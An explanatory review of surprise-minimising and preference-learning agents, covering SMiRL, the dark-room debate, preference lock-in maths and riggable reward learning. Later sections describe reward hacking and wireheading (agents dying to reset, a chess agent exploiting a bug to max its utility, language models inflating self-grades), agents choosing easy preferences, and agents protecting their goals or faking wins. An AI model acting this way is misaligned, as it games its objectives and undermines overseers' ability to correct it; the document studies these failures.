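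The remaining tasks used a simulated two-legged robot, with 12 random seeds. The robot slid towards a cliff, stood on a platform moving backwards at one metre per second, or balanced on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks. In the cliff task, it learned to brace against the ground, whereas the novelty-seeking agents jumped off.

SMiRL sometimes worked better with a curiosity bonus. In HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room on the far side, and the doors move between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the safe room. With a bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. A novelty bonus also improved the agent's gait on the moving platform.

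These successes depended on how Berseth and colleagues handled death. In the Doom tasks, SMiRL learned to die as soon as possible because this returned it to a familiar starting state, so they had to train it in "god mode", where it couldn't be killed. In Tetris, it quickly stacked pieces into a single tower to end the game, so they made the episode continue on a cleared board after each failure. The reward doesn't penalise dying itself, so the agent had a reason to avoid dying only once it no longer ended the episode.

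SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. This sped up learning in DefendTheLine and in a robot walking task, and reduced the frequency of deaths and falls. The benefit depends on how much weight SMiRL is given relative to the task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) tested several weights on a simulated controller that sets energy prices for office workers. With a weight of 0.12, the controller converged after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and weights of 0.25 and above gave worse results than leaving SMiRL out.

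### Stable and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events happen without the agent doing anything in particular. Tetris pieces keep falling, so a player who wants a predictable board has to clear rows. In a stable environment, such as an empty maze, the agent sees nothing new unless it explores.

An environment's stability can be measured by comparing the entropy experienced by a random agent, a novelty-seeker (RND) and a surprise-minimiser (SMiRL). In an unstable environment, the random agent should experience about as much entropy as RND, and SMiRL should experience much less. In a stable one, the random agent's entropy should be close to SMiRL's. For some of the games, the table shows the differences in entropy between RND and the random agent and between SMiRL and the random agent. A negative sum of the two differences indicates an unstable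 environment.

| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Berzerk, acting at random is nearly as predictable as anything SMiRL finds, so SMiRL has little to learn. Gravitar is a less clear case, since SMiRL lowers entropy more there than in Tetris, but the game counts as stable because RND raises it by even more. The measure also has the practical drawback that a designer has to train both agents to find out which one suits the environment.

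A SMiRL agent on the unchanging nine-tile lake would probably never leave tile 1. After its first observation, the density gives tile 1 a probability of 100%, so staying there earns ln 1, or 0, the highest reward possible with a categorical density. The agent would avoid the hole but never find the Frisbee. With a Gaussian density, the reward has no maximum, because the reward for staying at the mean keeps growing as the spread shrinks.

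### The dark room

Critics had raised the same problem for brains long before SMiRL. If living things minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Thornton, the information theorist, asks where the probabilities that define surprise come from. If they are the frequencies with which an agent receives different data, its best policy is to go to the least stimulating place and stay there. This argument applies fairly well to SMiRL and to an agent that learns its preferences by counting.

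Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model. The relevant quantity is H(s|m), the average surprise of a creature with model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of the signals themselves, which is low in a dark room. Evolution has given humans a model that predicts light, food and company, so a dark room surprises them and they leave. Cave animals stay because they have a different model.

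Sun and Firestone (2020) object in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger will not drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because hunger in an empty room is entirely predictable. They add that if people leave because they predict that they don't stay in dark rooms, a similar prediction could explain any behaviour. They compare this kind of explanation to the behaviourist claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

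Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the predictions behind action are optimistic. A body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation makes it look for food. But *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the word "optimism", because an agent that sought out dark rooms would be acting on its expectations in the same way.

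Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on curiosity instead. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period gains from learning about the world, even if leaving the room surprises it at first. Sun and Firestone had already objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which may not improve their predictions. Seth and colleagues accept that their account may not explain these activities in detail.

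In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) derive exploration from the divergence between likely and desired outcomes. An agent with equally desirable goals does best by visiting them all equally often. However, they assume that goals are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the agent senses.

### When the agent learns its preferences in the room

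Friston's reply works for an animal because the animal's expectations don't come from its time in the dark room. But an agent that learns its preferences by counting observations, starting with counts of 1 for light and 1 for dark, prefers dark by two to one after a single observation in the room.

Large starting counts help, up to a point. With 99 for light and 1 for dark, the first dark moment carries 4.6 nats of surprise, and an agent that can leave will do so at once. But if the door is locked, the two counts are equal after 98 dark observations, and any more make the agent prefer to stay. Multiplying both starting counts by ten raises this number to 980. The reply fully works only if the agent can't revise the relevant preference.

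The hunger argument is weaker. Van de Cruys and colleagues distinguish expectations about the body, which are innate and held with high precision, from goals that gain precision through repetition. They consider it a strength of the theory that an agent can learn its goals by Bayesian means. But an agent that learned all its goals by counting would come to prefer hunger if it was hungry often enough. Only the innate expectations make the animal leave the room, and the designer of an artificial agent has to supply them.

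Curiosity depends least on where preferences come from, because an agent can gain information whatever it prefers. But the bonus for gaining information normally shrinks as the agent learns, while its preference for familiar places keeps growing. Pepper agents settled down in a static lake even with a novelty bonus that never wore off. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' argument has a similar weakness, because goals that start out equal become unequal when the agent learns its preferences by counting uneven experience.

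Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) concede in *Cultivating creativity* that an agent can escape dark rooms only if it has prior beliefs that it should. They suggest that a changing environment can push such an agent into behaviour its model doesn't explicitly represent. This may help an agent whose environment keeps changing, but the dark-room problem arises in environments that stay the same.

The worry that self-prediction explains nothing is less serious for an artificial agent with fixed preferences, because anyone can read those preferences before the agent acts and check whether it behaves accordingly. If the agent learns its preferences by counting its past experiences, the explanation becomes circular again, because the agent stays in the room out of a preference it acquired by staying there.

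What counts as a dark room also depends on what the agent measures. In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, and another does nothing. A third expects neighbouring pixels to differ, so it wanders off and ends up at a tartan flag in a back room, much as Pepper agents ended up looking at grey walls. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a robot designer, would select the best of the four, but for robots this means that somebody still has to decide what they are for.

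### Seeking surprise as well as avoiding it

Some later agents can either minimise or maximise surprise. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced two test worlds with opposite demands. In a static maze, a surprise-maximiser found the exit, while a surprise-minimiser stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the maximiser did not catch them, but the minimiser did, because each catch removed a source of disorder.

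Their adaptive agent chooses between the two objectives at the start of each episode. It prefers the one that has moved the entropy of its states furthest from a random agent's, in either direction:

feedback = | H(agent) − H(random) | / H(random)

This feedback treats a large change in entropy as a sign that the agent has control. Over five seeds, the agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris. On a large field, it learned to catch more than half the butterflies. On a small field, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, the trained agent learned to avoid them, because this changed the entropy about as much as catching them did. The feedback measures how much influence an agent has, not whether it uses that influence well.

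An agent that seeks surprise can also get stuck, as a surprise-minimising agent can in a dark room. In a three-state example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits does best by choosing a source of randomness and staying there, even though it learns nothing from the variety.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, avoid switching altogether. They point out that Friston's reply needs inherited expectations, which an agent without preferences lacks. Their agent, PRIME, aims for information about how the world works and pays a penalty for randomness it can't learn to predict. They tested it on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field, with 15 seeds:

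| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement among networks | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL almost never found the exit and caught few more butterflies than the random agent, although the butterfly field should suit it. PRIME coped with both environments, but so did RND, an ordinary novelty-seeking agent, which did better in the maze and nearly as well with the butterflies. These maze figures are peak results. By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4% of episodes, and the other agents without a task reward had also declined. The theory behind PRIME predicts this decline, because an agent that has learned the maze gains nothing by going to the exit again.

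## Why early experience can settle the preferences

Once an agent has learned all it can about its world, it chooses plans only by its preferences. If it learned those preferences by counting outcomes, its choices also change them. Each plan it picks produces an outcome, which raises a count that shapes the next choice. In the Pepper paper, Sajid and colleagues describe this as a flow in both directions between acting and updating preferences. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to change its preferences. A case small enough to work out by hand shows how much can depend on the first few outcomes.

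### Two plans and two outcomes

Suppose an agent has two plans, each one step long. One always ends at the goal, and the other always ends in the hole. The agent already knows this, so neither plan offers any information or involves any ambiguity. The expected free energy of a plan is then just −ln p, where p is the agent's preference for the outcome it leads to. Putting this into the softmax rule gives:

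P(plan) ∝ exp(γ ln p) = p^γ

As before, γ is the precision of plan selection. The agent starts with a count of 1 for each outcome and, after every choice, adds 1 to the count for the resulting outcome. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. The numbers below are calculations for this simplified case, not experimental results. The theorems about the long run come from mathematical work on urn models.

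When γ is 1, the agent chooses each plan with a probability equal to its preference for that plan's outcome. This is the same process as Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

On average, another choice leaves the preference unchanged. After reaching the goal once, the agent has counts of 2 for the goal and 1 for the hole, so its preference for the goal is 2/3. It will choose the goal again with probability 2/3, which raises the preference to 3/4, or the hole with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average of these two results, weighted by probability, is 2/3, the same as before. This holds for any counts.

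Each run nevertheless converges. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic theorem that the share of red balls approaches a random limit. If the run starts with one ball of each colour, that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One agent might therefore end up choosing the goal 90% of the time, and an identical agent in the same lake 35% of the time.

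Most of the difference between runs arises early. After n choices, the variance between runs has reached n/(n+2) of its final value, which is a third after one choice, 83% after ten and 98% after a hundred. An agent that falls into the hole on its first choice has a 75% chance of preferring the hole in the long run.

The record of such a run is also misleading, because it doesn't show whether the agent discovered a taste it always had or acquired one by luck. Pemantle explains that the draws from the urn have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose fixed bias was picked at random beforehand, so no statistical test on the outcomes could distinguish the two explanations.

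### Sharper choices

When γ is 2, the agent squares its preferences before choosing, which exaggerates any lead. Suppose it has seen nothing but holes and its hole count has reached n. It picks the hole again with probability n²/(n²+1). The chance that it never picks anything else is the product of all these probabilities:

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … = π / sinh π ≈ 0.27

The goal has the same chance, so in 54% of runs the agent's first outcome is the only one it ever chooses. In the other runs, it tries both outcomes for a while and then permanently stops choosing one.

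| Precision γ | Chance that the second choice repeats the first | Long-run preference for the goal | Chance that the first outcome is the only one ever chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 50% in every run | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0 or 100% | 54% |
| 4 | 94% | 0 or 100% | 92% |
| Strict maximising | 100% | 0 or 100% | 100% |

An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan has to break a tie at random on its first choice. After that, the counts are 2 to 1 in favor of the option it picked, so it keeps picking that option, and that first random choice permanently determines its preferences.

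The long-run behaviour changes at a γ of exactly 1. Herman Rubin's argument for this, presented in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2009), gives each outcome its own alarm clock. When an outcome's count is n, its clock takes a random time to ring, averaging 1/n^γ. Each ring counts as one choice of that outcome and raises its count by 1. The clocks run independently, yet the order in which they ring has the same probabilities as the agent's choices. When γ is 2, the average time for infinitely many rings is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Each clock therefore rings infinitely many times in a finite time. The outcome whose clock does so first eventually takes every choice, and the other's count stops at a finite number. When γ is 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit, so neither clock rings infinitely many times in a finite time. *Fixation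 of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) shows more generally that one option eventually takes every choice, with probability one, exactly when the sum of these average times is finite.

When γ is below 1, the shares even out. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes a range, with γ between 1/2 and 1, where one outcome still eventually stays ahead forever, even as its share approaches 50%. If a designer later switched such an agent to strict maximising, that slight lead would determine which outcome it pursued.

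Lock-in can also take a long time to show. Oliveira proved that, when γ is 2, the chance that the losing outcome still holds a given share of the counts after n choices shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so watching ten times as long still leaves a tenth as many undecided runs. But a lead is very hard to reverse once the total is large, and an outcome with 52% of the counts will then almost certainly never fall back to 51%. A test that ends while an agent still seems balanced could therefore miss a preference that is about to become permanent.

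Pepper instead takes the plan that scores best under preferences drawn at random from its counts. In the two-plan case, with a new draw before each choice, an agent with a hole count of n and a goal count of 1 picks the hole with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a 0.29 chance that a run only ever reaches the hole, and the same chance for the goal, so 58% of runs never leave their first outcome. This is about as much lock-in as a γ of 2 produces, even though the preferences are drawn at random.

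### Faster learning

A learning rate of α with starting counts of 1 gives the same preferences as a rate of 1 with starting counts of 1/α. When γ is 1, Pólya's theorem, which also covers starting amounts that aren't whole numbers, gives a long-run preference with a Beta(1/α, 1/α) distribution. (The beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two categories.)

| Learning rate | Preference for the first outcome after seeing it once | Chance that one outcome ends up with over 90% of the preference |
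|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 41% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% |

With a learning rate of 10, most agents develop an extreme preference, although their choices are no sharper than before and nothing about the lake justifies it. With a rate of 0.1, nearly all of them stay close to indifferent. But at a higher precision, γ = 2, even slow learners end up with a single outcome, because the sum of the reciprocals is finite at any learning rate. They take longer to get there, and the first outcome matters less.

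### What the two-plan lake leaves out

A real agent usually has something left to learn, so information gain draws it towards the plan it knows less about. Suppose γ is 2 and the less familiar plan always gets a bonus of 0.69 nats, which multiplies that plan's weight by four. As long as neither outcome has more than 80% of the preference, the bonus pulls the agent back towards an even split. Above 80%, the bonus is too small to do this, and the preference locks in. In most agents the bonus shrinks as they learn, so this threshold falls towards 50%.

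*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) describes a similar trap for a simulated bacterium learning how its world works. When the bacterium acted only on its goals, it could collect data that confirmed its early mistakes, which the paper calls a "bad bootstrap". Seeking information let it escape. This remedy works for a model of the world because new observations can contradict the model. But an agent that has learned to prefer the hole can explore the whole lake without finding anything that contradicts its preference, so exploring helps only by adding to the other counts.

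Outcomes the agent can't avoid pull its preferences back towards the middle. Suppose the ice is slippery and each plan produces the other plan's outcome one time in ten. The two plans then differ less in expected free energy, and the agent behaves as if its precision were 0.8γ. The slips also keep adding to the count for the outcome the agent isn't aiming for. When γ is 1, these effects mean that chance no longer decides the final preferences, and every run drifts to an even split. But when γ is above about 1.56, preferences can again settle at either of two values. When γ is 2, these are preferences of roughly 86% and 14% for the goal, and chance decides which one a run reaches.

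Even where outcomes eventually even out, this can take so long that they are locked in for any practical purpose. Pemantle's survey describes an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour after each draw. Its share of red always approaches one half, but the rate given in the survey implies that halving the remaining distance takes more than 10^150 times as many draws as have already been made.

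Absorbing states have the opposite effect in two ways. First, an agent that gets stuck in a state adds to that state's count at every time step. If a fall adds twelve counts to the hole and a visit to the goal adds one, then even with γ at 1, the goal's count grows only as the twelfth root of the hole's. Every run ends up preferring the hole, whatever happened first, so the outcome is systematically biased instead of random.

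The second is that a plan's score adds up over its steps. On the nine-tile lake of Sajid and colleagues, a fallen agent spends twelve steps in the hole. After one fall, its learned preferences favor the hole over the goal by 2 to 1 at each of those steps. If the agent has nothing left to learn, a plan that returns to the hole is therefore 2¹², or 4,096, times as probable as one that reaches the goal, even when γ is 1. This may be why the experiment produced hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers rather than agents with mixed tastes. A designer also can't judge the risk of lock-in from γ alone, because spending twelve steps in the same outcome has the same effect on choice as multiplying γ by twelve.

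Volatility weakens lock-in only when the agent doesn't know that its environment has changed. If the goal and the hole swap places and the agent knows it, the agent switches plans and gets the outcome it already preferred. If it doesn't know, it follows its old plan, gets the other outcome and adds to that outcome's count. A strict maximiser that never noticed the swap would always get whichever outcome it currently preferred less, so its counts would stay roughly even. Pepper's agents had frozen models, so they could make this mistake on a new map.

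Forgetting makes lock-in inevitable at a γ of 1, where it would otherwise never be complete, even though forgetting sounds like a cure for stale preferences. Suppose the agent multiplies all its counts by 0.9 before adding each new observation. Only the ratios between counts affect its choices, so this is equivalent to keeping the old counts and giving each new observation 1/0.9 times the weight of the last. *Time-dependent Pólya urn* (Sidorova, 2018) proved that when the added weight grows exponentially like this, one colour eventually shuts out the other with certainty. With a short memory, the preference keeps fluctuating until a long streak of one outcome reduces the other's count to almost nothing, and the other outcome never recovers.

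The remedy is to let the counts from experience decay but always keep the one starting count for each outcome, so that neither preference can reach zero. The agent's preference for the goal then fluctuates around 50% indefinitely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Pepper agents that discarded old counts kept exploring, which fits this kind of forgetting better than the kind in which the starting counts also decay.

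### When preferences change what an agent learns

The two-plan agent knows exactly where each plan leads, but when an agent is still learning its model, its preferences also affect which parts of the model it improves. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, from October 2026, measured this effect. Its simulated creatures live on a 6-by-6 grid with one food tile and one water tile. Hunger and thirst worsen at every step. Drinking requires going underwater, which uses up oxygen. A creature dies if any of the three needs reaches its limit. Each creature plans three steps ahead with γ set to 1.

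A creature senses its needs through noisy signals and learns what they mean by Dirichlet counting. It gets no bonus for improving this model of its signals. In one version, its preferences are fixed. In another, a rule raises its preference for food when it believes it is hungry and for water when it believes it is thirsty. A third version keeps the preferences fixed but sharpens the signal for the most urgent need, and a fourth combines the rule with the sharper signal. Each version ran on 11 layouts with 8 random seeds per layout, for 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

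| Version | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | 0.56 |
| Shifting preferences | 0.67 |
| Sharper signals | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The gain from shifting preferences alone is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.27.

The effect on learning is clearer. In a separate run of 30 longer episodes, creatures with shifting preferences visited a smaller fraction of the possible need levels than those with fixed preferences, by about 7 to 12 percentage points. The researchers scored each learned model by the probability it gave to the correct signal. With shifting preferences, the score was 0.02 to 0.04 lower averaged over all levels, but 0.008 higher on the levels the creatures visited. So these creatures learned their usual conditions at least as well and knew less about the rest, because their preferences had changed where they went.

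In a test on 72 new layouts, sorted by difficulty beforehand, shifting preferences improved survival by 0.08 on average. The effect was largest on the easiest third (+0.19) and about zero on the hardest third (−0.008). On the original layouts, shifting preferences had seemed to help only the creatures that were struggling. That was the main support here for the idea that strong preferences are most useful to an agent in trouble, and the larger test did not confirm it.

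The study demonstrates only half of the loop, because the creatures' preferences changed their experience but came from a rule the researchers wrote, not from that experience. The nine-tile lake and Pepper are small examples of the other half, in which experience forms preferences. Both effects would act on an agent that learned its model and its preferences by counting. It would come to prefer what it had visited and would know too little about everything else to predict what it was missing.

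### Lock-in, drift and a changed world

Preference drift is movement away from the preferences a designer intended. With lock-in, the drift stops at preferences determined by early luck, and new experience mostly reinforces them. The agent that forgets its experience but keeps its starting counts never stops drifting. Its preferences keep changing even though the lake stays the same, so its past behaviour is a poor predictor of its future behaviour.

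Preferences can also change for a good reason. Suppose a designer wants an agent to fetch the Frisbee, and the agent has learned to prefer tile 6 because the Frisbee was there. If the Frisbee moves to tile 8, the agent's preference should change to tile 8 too. An agent that had learned to prefer the Frisbee itself could keep its preference and would only need to learn where the Frisbee is now. So whether a change is justified depends on what the preference was for, which the counts don't record.

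One agent's counts are therefore not enough to tell these cases apart. Running several copies from the same start with different random seeds provides more evidence. If the copies settle in different places and stay there, the cause is lock-in. If they all keep moving independently of one another, the cause is continuing drift. If they all move the same way soon after the lake changes, they are responding to the change, though someone still has to judge whether the response serves the original purpose. Copies that all settle in the same place are harder to interpret, because an absorbing hole would produce that result as readily as a good goal would.

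Lock-in can also prevent a justified change. An agent that always goes to tile 6 will find the Frisbee gone, but its count for tile 6 still rises with every visit. It has no reason to look on tile 8 unless something other than its preferences sends it there.

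## Whether the agent can steer its own preference learning

An agent can develop a lasting preference for the hole without considering its future preferences. But if it understood its own counting rule, it could choose experiences in order to acquire certain preferences, perhaps because they would be easy to satisfy. Whether it does this depends on how it plans, provided the learning rule makes it possible.

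*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for the learning rule. Its agents learn a reward function while acting to maximise it, so anything that affects the learning also affects their expected reward.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

A reward-learning process, in their sense, takes the complete history of what an agent did and observed and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. This definition is broad enough to cover rules that nobody would call learning.

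A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history is just evidence about those facts:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

The sum is over all environments the agent considers possible. The agent's actions can affect how soon it discovers which environment it is in, but not which reward function is correct in that environment.

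Being unriggable is a weaker condition. The expected reward function is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how probable the agent's history will make them. The process is unriggable if this function is the same for every policy the agent could follow, from any point in the episode onwards, and riggable otherwise.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because becoming a banker is easier. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the child believes about the parents.

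If the child believes that the parents agree, and that they are equally likely to favour either career, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals which career they both favour.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is not uninfluenceable. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so banking would have to be right in every family where the mother would say "banker", including one where the father would say "doctor". The same reasoning about the father's answer would make medicine right in that family. Both can't be right, so no fact about the family settles the career.

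In the last version, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". This process is riggable, since the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

A child who maximises expected reward will even give up reward to do this. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever the career. Asking her is then worse for a banker and worse for a doctor, but the child still asks her and ends up with 9 points instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice. If the process is riggable, the reward functions can always be reassigned so that the agent would make one.

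### An unriggable process that goes wrong

An agent can still defeat the purpose of an unriggable learning process. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, the agent has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

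Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, if they can use a large enough set of possible environments.

In the career example with independent parents, if the parents would disagree, the constructed process gives a reward function that is half banker and half doctor. If both would say "banker", it gives 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these two cases equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is the banker function.

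An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from changing its goal, but the goal can still be bad. In this theorem, the original and constructed processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also loses on purpose.

### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour can write that reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by changing the contents. More generally, the designer picks a fixed default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

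They tested this in a small grid version of the career example. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent counts as half banker and half doctor.

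The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer is the right one for it whether or not it asks her. The table shows the reward from each agent's best policy, measured by the mother's answer for both agents.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
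|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even chances | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, even chances | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but must hear her say it before it can become a banker. In the second row, it knows that either parent would make it a doctor, so it avoids both. It expects 4.9 for taking the money, by its own half-and-half standard.

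The remedy requires the agent to predict what would have happened under a default policy, which someone has to choose well. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants an unriggable process therefore has to settle a great deal before the agent starts running.

### Preference counting is riggable

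These definitions apply to agents that learn preferences by counting if we treat the weight an agent gives each outcome as the probability that this outcome is its goal. Armstrong and colleagues didn't study such agents, so the calculations below use their definitions but are not results from their paper.

Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 each for the goal and the hole, or Dir(1, 1). One action always leads to the goal and the other to the hole. After one step, the goal's mean weight is 2/3 if the agent took the first action and 1/3 if it took the second. The expected weight depends on the policy, so the process is riggable. The agent is in the same position as the child who knows what each parent will say.

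Over n steps, the expected weight of the goal is:

(1 + expected number of visits to the goal) / (n + 2)

Counting is therefore unriggable only if the agent has no control over how often it reaches the outcomes it counts, and an agent without that control would have little use for preferences. Larger starting counts reduce the agent's influence on what it learns to prefer but don't remove it. With Dir(100, 100), the goal's weight is 50.2% after one action and 49.8% after the other.

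The urn model is riggable even with a precision γ of 1. At that precision, one more choice leaves the agent's preference unchanged on average, but this average holds for a single policy, in which the agent samples its plans in proportion to its preferences. An unriggable process would have the same average under every policy, whereas an agent that always walks to the goal is certain to increase the goal's weight.

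When the agent doesn't know where the Frisbee is, counting can be unriggable for one episode. Suppose the agent has to walk to tile 6 or tile 8 and considers the Frisbee equally likely to be on either. Both walks give the goal an expected weight of one half. However, the process is already influenceable, because if the Frisbee is on tile 6, the agent learns to prefer the goal by walking there and the hole by walking to tile 8. The first walk also reveals where the Frisbee is, so the process is riggable from then on.

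The counterfactual remedy would work here too. The agent would count the outcomes that a default policy would have produced instead of the outcomes of its own policy. But if the default policy wandered at random over a lake that is mostly ice, the agent would learn to prefer ice.

### Agents that ignore the change

A riggable learning process lets an agent steer its preferences, but the agent's planner might not use this ability. For example, the Pepper agents of Sajid and colleagues plan using only their current preferences, which change as a side effect of what they do.

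Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this type of agent in general. The agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, even though that function may change. They show that it has no incentive to change or protect its reward function if that function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. Preference counts satisfy both conditions unless someone else reads them and reacts. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that Q-learning may naturally belong to this type.

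### Agents that choose easy preferences

Other agents, such as SMiRL, can account for the change. An active inference planner already considers what it would learn about its model of the world by following a plan. If a designer extended this to the agent's preference counts and scored each future step by the preferences the agent would have then, the agent could choose its preferences along with its outcomes.

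Suppose an agent has counts of 3 for the goal and 1 for the hole. It can always enter the hole, but its attempts to reach the goal succeed 60% of the time and otherwise end in the hole. It has nothing left to learn, so the score for each step is the average log preference of the outcome. Under its current preferences, trying for the goal scores −0.73 nats and entering the hole scores −1.39, so an agent that ignores how its preferences will change tries for the goal.

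Now suppose the agent scores each step by the preferences it will hold just before that step, and compares always trying for the goal with always entering the hole. Trying for the goal scores better over up to six steps. Over seven steps, the goal scores −5.11 and the hole −4.79, and the hole's advantage grows with more steps. An agent that plans seven or more steps ahead therefore heads for the hole on its first move, although it currently prefers the goal by three to one, because it will soon prefer the hole and can reach it every time.

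In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) call an agent "hedonistic" if it values the future by the utility function it will have then. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 for every situation. They prove that this is optimal for a hedonistic agent. A counting agent can't give everything the maximum preference, because its preferences have to sum to one. The best it can do is concentrate them on whatever it can produce most reliably.

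An agent can lower its own standards without reasoning about them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests language models that grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, training drove the reward close to its maximum of 1 while accuracy stayed low. Reward and accuracy continued to move together when the models graded themselves but the grade didn't affect the reward. Reinforcement was enough to inflate the grades, so even if an agent's planner ignores changes in its preferences, a designer who tuned the agent for how well it satisfied its own preferences could get the same result.

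### Agents that protect their present goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would do the opposite and protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument in their 2016 paper. They found that it depends on two features of the agent's design:

| Type of agent | Whose utility function judges the future | Does it foresee how a change would affect its later actions? | Attitude to changing its goals |
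|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Not necessarily | Seeks easier goals |
| Ignorant | Its own, as it is now | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its own, as it is now | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

They prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will modify itself only in ways that keep its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone even if it found the bug, because a future self content with any position would win fewer games. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it appears to be winning.

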